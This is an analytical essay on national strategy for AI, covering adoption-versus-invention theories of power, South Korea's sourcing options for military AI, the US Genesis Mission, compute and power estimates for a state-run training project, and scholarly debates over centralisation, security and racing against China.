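Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that adopting new technologies decided earlier contests between great powers, rather than inventing and dominating a new industry. Technologies with many uses, such as electricity, raise productivity only when they spread through the whole economy, which takes decades. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits the spread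 of machine tools and standardised parts across American industry, helped by broad training in mechanical engineering. In the 1980s Japan was ahead in several kinds of electronics, but the United States had more people who could apply computers in other businesses.

If AI follows this pattern, a middle power would gain more from training ordinary engineers than from paying for a frontier model. Market allocation would usually suit such a country better too, because firms seeking customers spread AI to offices and factories that a secret programme would not reach. But Ding's theory rests on three industrial revolutions, and the countries he compares differed in many other ways. AI also reaches users faster than electricity did, since using a chatbot doesn't require rewiring a factory. And an early lead might last longer than in his cases if AI speeds up AI research.

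Ding is mainly concerned with economic power. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) considers military power, and also compares AI to the combustion engine or electricity, which made many different weapons possible. Horowitz argues that if armies can use AI that is close to commercial products, it will spread quickly and the first country to have it will gain little. If military uses need a lot of separate development, the United States and China could keep a larger lead. In a 2010 book, Horowitz argued that a military innovation spreads more slowly when it costs more and when armed forces have to reorganise more to use it. Aircraft carriers, for example, are expensive and require extensive reorganisation, and few navies have adopted them.

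Horowitz's condition is the same as the usable share. Commercial technology narrows military gaps in drafting and translation, where that share is high. The Nvidia computers found in Russian drones show that parts can spread even where finished products don't. But Horowitz was writing about narrow AI in 2018, before a single training computer cost billions of dollars. Since then, the ability to build frontier models has become more concentrated, although the ability to use them has spread.

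The crossover model shows how much slow adoption can cost an army. If two armies use the same commercial frontier and can use the same share of it, the first has

exp(g(L₂ − L₁))

times the capability of the second, where L₁ and L₂ are their adoption lags. Suppose the first army uses open-weight models that are four months behind but adopts them in one year, while the second gets the best closed models but takes two years. With g = 0.5, the first army is about 40% ahead. A few months' delay in access matters less than a year's delay in procurement.

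### South Korea's options

South Korea has a strong technology industry and close ties between its large companies and its armed forces. Its firms also make most of the advanced memory in AI chips, which gives it some bargaining power. But as of June 2026, it had no major AI computing cluster publicly known to be operating, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. It could get AI for its armed forces in four main ways, and the first two depend on market allocation.

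| Route | What South Korea gets | When | Who sets the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent closed American models | The best public models | Civilians at release, soldiers after security checks | The developer and the US government |
| Download open-weight models | Finished models to run on its own computers | Three to four months after the closed frontier, longer for cybersecurity | The developer's licence, but nobody can withdraw the files |
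| Buy from a US military programme | Complete systems, perhaps with features removed | After US forces have them, if Washington agrees | The US government |
| Run its own military programme | Systems designed for its own needs | After it has hired staff and obtained chips | Its own government, though Washington can restrict the chips |

The crossover model's invented values allow a rough estimate of the difference after five years. Under market allocation, South Korean forces are assumed to use open-weight models four months behind the frontier and, like US forces, to take two years to adopt them. Under US military direction, Washington is assumed to share complete systems three years after its own forces get them. A South Korean programme is assumed to start at half the frontier's capability and to grow as fast as the American one, which is generous. Capability at the frontier starts at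 1.

| Source of military AI | US forces, year 5 | South Korean forces, year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Market, for drafting reports (usable share 0.8) | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Market, for drone guidance (usable share 0.1) | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| US state programme | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| South Korean state programme | – | 1.9 |

In year five, US forces are slightly more capable at drafting reports with AI under US military direction than under market allocation, while South Korean forces get almost twice as much capability from the market as from the United States. US forces are 1.2 times as capable as South Korean forces under market allocation and 2.5 times as capable under US military direction. The United States would have to share its systems within about ten months for South Korean forces to do as well as they would from the market.

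The result is the opposite for drone guidance. South Korea's own programme gives it about five times as much capability as the market does, and even American systems that arrive three years late are better than adapted commercial ones. So its government could reasonably use open-weight models for office work and planning, and spend its research money on drones.

These figures assume supplies continue. If Washington cut off cloud access in a crisis, a downloaded model would still work, but only on computers South Korea already had.

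## Scenario studies of a government-led AI project

The US military programme in the South Korean example is hypothetical. No government has taken over the development of frontier AI, so the evidence about what would happen if one did consists of calculations and arguments.

### From the Commission to the Genesis Mission

The best-known proposal came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. MeriTalk reports that the first of its 32 recommendations was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every mental task. The Commission gave the Pentagon a part in the project but, according to *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, stressed partnerships with companies and offered no specific investment strategy. It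 therefore called for a race without settling who would own the computers or choose the research, the decisions that distinguish military direction from a large subsidy.

Two years later, no such programme exists. AFP's *Trump launches 'Genesis Mission' to speed AI-driven research* (2025) reports that President Trump did compare the scope of a different programme, the Genesis Mission, to the Manhattan Project when he launched it in November 2025. The mission belongs to the Department of Energy, which runs 17 national laboratories and builds America's nuclear weapons. It aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, mostly by giving researchers better AI tools, data and computing.

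The Department of Energy had allocated about $250 million to Genesis Mission research teams by July 2026, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026), and it added $159 million in October, according to Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026). Together that is less than a tenth of 1% of what the four largest American AI investors plan to spend this year. The first year's awards cover 297 projects on subjects such as chip design, critical minerals and fusion, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

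Companies and other partners have promised over $800 million, including computing credits and access to models, according to the Department of Energy (2026). This is more than the department has awarded. Researchers use frontier models through a gateway on the mission's platform, which the department demonstrated in July after several delays. So the state chooses the scientific problems, while private laboratories still build the models. The mission works much more like a civilian science agency than a military-led project, although national security is among its purposes and its consortium includes five nuclear weapons sites.

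In *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, IFP recommends that Congress require concrete goals, which seems sensible because there is no agreed way to tell whether science has become twice as productive. There is also a dispute about whether the mission is crowding out other research within the government's budget. Its leader, Darío Gil, rejects reports that his office is diverting other research money to it, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

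Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. In the case of a government-led project, the analogy has had little effect on policy so far. In *Lead the World in SI*, the White House still describes its approach as empowering the private sector and promoting competition.

### How large a training run could a state afford?

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, calculated what a project on the scale of the 1960s Moon landings could build. At its peak, NASA received about 0.8% of US output, which would be $244 billion a year today. The Manhattan Project's peak was 0.4%, or $122 billion. Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, assumed three years of spending at NASA's share, followed by one training run of 100 days. The number of arithmetic operations is then

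0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2×10¹⁰ × 8.64×10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2×10²⁹.

The 0.8 is the share of the money that buys hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with a dollar buying 30% more computing power each year. An Nvidia H100 chip performs 2.2×10¹⁰ operations per second for each dollar it costs, and 100 days contain 8.64 million seconds. In practice, chips reach about 40% of their theoretical speed, but they run twice as fast with less precise arithmetic.

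Berg and Ho describe the result as about 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4, but dividing it by their own figure for GPT-4 gives about 5,600. The multiple of 10,000 fits their headline estimate of 2×10²⁹, which lies between this result and the 3×10²⁹ from a second calculation based on Nvidia's sales.

They also estimate that the project would be about two years ahead of trend, which looks too high. The largest model at the time, xAI's Grok 3, came out in February 2025 and had used about 4×10²⁶ operations in training. If training runs kept growing fourfold each year, they would reach 1.2×10²⁹ operations around spring 2029 and the headline figure a few months later. A state project that finished at the end of 2027 would therefore be 15 to 20 months ahead of trend.

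Private spending has since overtaken the budget in this scenario. The four largest American investors plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 alone, about as much as the scenario's budget for three years ($732 billion, at $244 billion a year). The table applies the same formula to other budgets and to the government's existing machines.

| What pays for or performs the run | Operations in 100 days |
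|---|---|
| Three years at NASA's peak share of output | 1.2×10²⁹ |
| Three years at the Manhattan Project's peak share | 5.9×10²⁸ |
| The four firms' 2026 capital spending, if all of it went on AI systems | 1.2×10²⁹ |
| The same, if half of it went on AI systems | 5.8×10²⁸ |
| All the Energy Department's supercomputers | 1.4×10²⁸ |

The last row uses the total of 4×10²¹ low-precision operations per second from Myshatyn's *Genesis Mission* (2026) and assumes that "low precision" means the same thing in both calculations.

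The third row doesn't mean that any company could perform such a run today, because the money is divided between four rivals and much of it pays for things other than training models. But the comparison removes the simplest argument for a national project, that only a state could afford the next step. Berg and Ho had partly conceded this when they noted that $244 billion a year was in line with the trend in private purchases of Nvidia's hardware. Most of the speed-up in their scenario came from pooling everybody's chips to train one model.

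### Pooling, power and permits

Berg and Ho estimate that putting the country's chips under one organisation would give it four to five times the computing power of the largest existing project. If computing power grows fourfold a year, that equals a year of growth or slightly more. The newer ownership shares given in the previous section suggest a smaller gain. Combining the chips of the five largest American owners would give a project 2.8 times Google's computing power, equal to about nine months of growth.

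This is a single jump, and it may come at the cost of slower growth afterwards. Chips that train the national model can't also serve paying customers, whose money funds the next generation of chips. The crossover model from the theory section shows how long the benefit would last. If pooling brings progress forward by h years, but growth then falls from g to g′, the project loses its advantage over what the separate firms would have achieved after

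t = gh ÷ (g − g′).

With h = 0.75, g = 0.5 and g′ = 0.4, that takes 3.75 years. If g′ were 0.3, it would take less than two years. A government that expected a decisive contest within two years might accept this trade-off, but one planning for a decade probably should not. These growth rates are invented, and a very well-run project might not slow down at all.

A state could also help with electricity. Berg and Ho estimate that a run on 27 million H100-equivalent chips at one site would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), more than New York City's average use. They think the government could get this power from the 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity planned for 2027, using the Defense Production Act to give the project priority.

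The 7.4 GW estimate is probably too low. That many H100s would draw about 34 GW at the power rating Berg and Ho use. They reasonably assume that newer chips will be more efficient, but they also seem to multiply the power by the 40% utilisation rate. A chip running at 40% of its theoretical speed still draws most of its rated power. Without that multiplication, the project would need up to 18.5 GW, about twice the planned gas capacity. The project could spread the run over several sites, but electricity would be a more serious limit than Berg and Ho suggest.

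None of this help requires public ownership. A government can also approve power lines and data centres faster for private firms, and every firm would benefit. Pooling chips is different, because competitors are unlikely to hand theirs over voluntarily. The project might also need time to use the pooled chips well. Berg and Ho warn that very large training runs need smaller trial runs first, and that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips just when a government most wanted the project.

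### One project or several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare a single Western project with several competing ones. They conclude that centralisation is "probably net bad", but stress their uncertainty. They consider how centralisation, whatever its purpose, would affect racing, the concentration of power and the theft of models.

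Rival laboratories have a reason to skip safety work that would delay a release. A single project should face less of this pressure because it has no Western competitor, though teams inside it might still race each other. Hadshar and Davidson reply that regulation could also restrain rival firms, and that competition sometimes improves safety, as when companies look for faults in each other's models or customers prefer the safer product.

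The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling would lengthen the American lead, and a country with a long lead has time to stop and test. In late 2026 the best Chinese model was about three months behind, so a nine-month gain from pooling would extend the lead to a year. But if China pooled its own chips and gained the same amount, the lead would return to three months, and both countries would be developing AI faster.

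A long lead also helps safety only if the leader uses it to slow down. In September 2026, however, Trump said the United States was "leading China by a lot" and would not be "putting on brakes", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). In Hadshar and Davidson's analysis, a military purpose matters most to whether the leader slows down. They suggest a government that centralised AI to beat China would find it politically harder to pause, even if its lead had grown. A central project with a scientific or commercial aim would face less of that pressure.

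Hadshar and Davidson's main objection is that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no competitor with the expertise to expose abuses, and no commercial reason to offer its best models to everyone else. It would also work closely with the president's staff. A small group inside the project could keep the most advanced systems to itself, or secretly train them to obey particular people, which would make a coup easier. Hadshar and Davidson consider remedies such as letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models. They doubt that these would last, because a government could reverse the policy without losing customers to a rival, as a company would.

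Supporters of nationalisation answer that private AI concentrates power too. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to leaving such a dangerous technology to "oligarchs". This is a reasonable concern, since five companies own most of the world's AI computing power. But those companies compete with each other, and none of them commands an army. An independent company can also refuse the government's terms, as Anthropic did. Military direction would remove that check, and secrecy would make it harder for Congress or journalists to provide another. Central control therefore creates most of the concentration of power, and a military purpose makes it worse.

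A single project would have fewer systems to protect from theft and better access to government security experts. But it would also be a more tempting target, and thieves might start trying earlier. It could also give them more ways in if it employed more people than the separate companies would have. Hadshar and Davidson think the government could secure several companies instead, but they say they aren't security experts and could be wrong.

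They also reject the claim that rising training costs make centralisation inevitable. If AGI would earn R and cost C to train, two projects that split the market equally would each earn R ÷ 2, so both can survive if R is more than twice C. Rising costs are therefore likely to reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one.

Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals below 10%. Someone who thought it much higher might accept more concentrated power in exchange for safety. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher consider that catastrophe the default outcome, but they don't favour a national project either and would prefer an international halt. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence until people know how to control it. They rate the risk of losing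 control as high under both a US national project and today's lightly regulated market. They rate the risk of misuse as lower under the national project, because fewer people would have dangerous models, but the risks of war and of a permanent authoritarian regime as higher. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. The national project in their paper also aims at American control over AI worldwide, so its high risk of war comes at least partly from that aim, and not only from having one laboratory instead of five.

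### A secured national project

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) treat security as the first priority. They run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises on AI and national security, and spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including laboratory staff, intelligence professionals and former special forces soldiers. They conclude that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, and that "there is no lead for us to lose" until the laboratories are secure.

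If they are right, market allocation has a serious hidden drawback, because a company bears its own losses from a theft but not the damage to national security. This is the Nelson–Arrow problem in reverse, since the firm's decisions harm outsiders rather than benefit them. However, much of the evidence comes from unnamed people, and the published version leaves out some passages. China's small lag behind the frontier doesn't confirm the thefts, since its laboratories' own research and distillation could also explain it.

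Harris and Harris want a new data centre with security designed in from the start, because existing ones contain Chinese components that could hide backdoors for spying or sabotage. Replacing those suppliers would take years. They also want a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, so that no single person could control a superintelligent system, and a way for the public to benefit from the system later.

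Better locks and background checks would make sense whatever the model was for. But Harris and Harris also want the project to use what it builds against its rivals, by disrupting similar work abroad and developing AI that could deny adversaries the use of their own capabilities. This part depends on a military purpose, and it changes the risk of war a great deal. A Chinese government that expected sabotage would have reason to strike first, or at least to sabotage American data centres. Offensive use might also make accidents more likely, because Harris and Harris want to build such a weapon quickly, though they acknowledge that it is useless if it behaves unpredictably.

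In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how to make a centralised project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether to centralise. She proposes a board of technical experts with legal power to block new training runs, emergency pauses that either staff or leaders could start, and protected ways for staff to disagree. Urgent warnings would go to top leaders through a channel modelled on one that US intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

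Such checks would use up some of the time that centralisation saves. OpenAI's safety rules, which Hastings-Woodhouse cites as a precedent, call for new tests each time a model's effective compute doubles. The training run that Berg and Ho describe is about eight doublings beyond Grok 3. If each review took a month and training paused until it was finished, the reviews would take up eight of the nine months that pooling might gain.

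She wants the project to be able to give up the race if it finds that it can't control what it is building. A scientific agency could announce that result and stop, but a defence ministry that stopped would be letting an adversary continue without it, so its officials would probably demand stronger proof of any warning. The board's legal power would therefore matter more in a military project than in a civilian one, and the president would have more reason to override it.

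### An allied partnership

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. He ranks it against the two alternatives on seven properties, where 1 is best.

| Property | Private projects | One national project | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
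| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The allied partnership ranks first on five of the seven properties, but these are Belfield's own rankings, and he presents them as a contribution to an unsettled debate. Private projects rank above a single national project on four of the seven, including peace and misuse, though he does not emphasise this. Someone who accepted his rankings but thought an allied partnership was politically impossible would have to choose between the safer national project and the more peaceful private ones.

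He argues that sharing the project among several allied governments and companies would help keep the peace by making a surprise attack harder. A national leader could secretly order a sudden attack using advanced AI, but would struggle to persuade the partners to join one without anybody finding out. The partners would also have to tell each other when training runs started and what tests showed, and they could share some of this with China to reassure it.

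Belfield expects the United States to make the final decisions and run security, and mostly just inform and consult its allies. That would make the partnership easier for Washington to accept, but it weakens his case. Chinese officials would see a project under American command whose other members are America's military allies. Those allies could threaten to leave, and the ones that make essential chips or chip-making machines would have real leverage, but many also depend on the United States for protection.

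Sharing the cost is now a weaker reason for the partnership, because private spending has grown so much since Belfield wrote. Access to equipment is a better reason, because the most advanced chip-making machines come from the Netherlands and most of the best chips come from Taiwan.

The difference between his national and allied projects comes partly from their membership and partly from their purpose. If the partners built weapons together, they would still benefit from sharing costs and chips, but the project would do much less to reassure China. A military purpose would therefore raise the risk of war more for an allied project than for any of the other proposals. The effect on safety is less clear. Several governments would still have to agree or at least not object, which could slow reckless decisions, but they could discuss much less in public.

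### The case against racing

All the projects described so far assume that somebody in the West should try to reach AGI quickly, or at least prepare to. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing isn't in any country's interest, even the likely winner's. The paper presents the argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced.

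| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4 | 2, lowered to 1 |

The two philosophers assign a lower payoff to a mutual race because it increases several risks, including loss of control, misuse and nuclear war. AI might locate submarines and missiles well enough to make a first strike tempting, or leave commanders too little time to question a false alarm. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models.

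Lowering the payoff doesn't change the logic of the game, however. A country that expects its rival to race still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The argument works only if a country's choice influences its rival's. Let p be the chance that the rival races if the country races, and q the chance that it races if the country holds back. Racing gives an average payoff of 4 − 3p and holding back gives 3 − 3q, so holding back is better when

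p − q > 1/3.

If starting a national project raises the chance of a Chinese one from 40% to 60%, racing is still the better choice. If it raises the chance from 30% to 80%, holding back is better. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs is meaningful, so the one-third threshold is an illustration. It still shows that the two sides of the debate need to argue about how much a national project would raise the chance of a Chinese one.

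They also doubt that the winner would gain as much as supporters of racing expect. A slightly better model probably wouldn't let one country dominate another, and a very large lead is hard to keep when rivals can copy or steal models. A country that feared permanent defeat could also attack its rival's data centres. Supporters reply that AI may soon improve itself so quickly that even a short lead becomes decisive. That would make winning more valuable, but it would also give the loser a stronger reason to start a war.

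A military purpose matters because it affects what rivals believe. If the Pentagon announced a project to gain a decisive advantage, Chinese leaders would have little reason to doubt it, and p would probably rise. A civilian project would be less alarming, but still a concern, because the government could later put the same model to military use. The Pentagon's insistence on "any lawful use" of the models it buys must already make private laboratories seem less civilian to Chinese leaders. So keeping the purpose civilian reduces the risk of war only if other countries can check that it stays civilian. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a central project work on this problem, for example by developing chips whose past use can be verified.

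Some signs suggest that the two governments can influence each other. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On the day the news appeared, Trump told reporters he would "rather not integrate" with China on AI. In November, after meeting Xi Jinping again, he said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", and his Treasury secretary said both sides wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). China's record of the meeting adds little detail, and a promise about military decisions would not limit how fast either country trains its next model.
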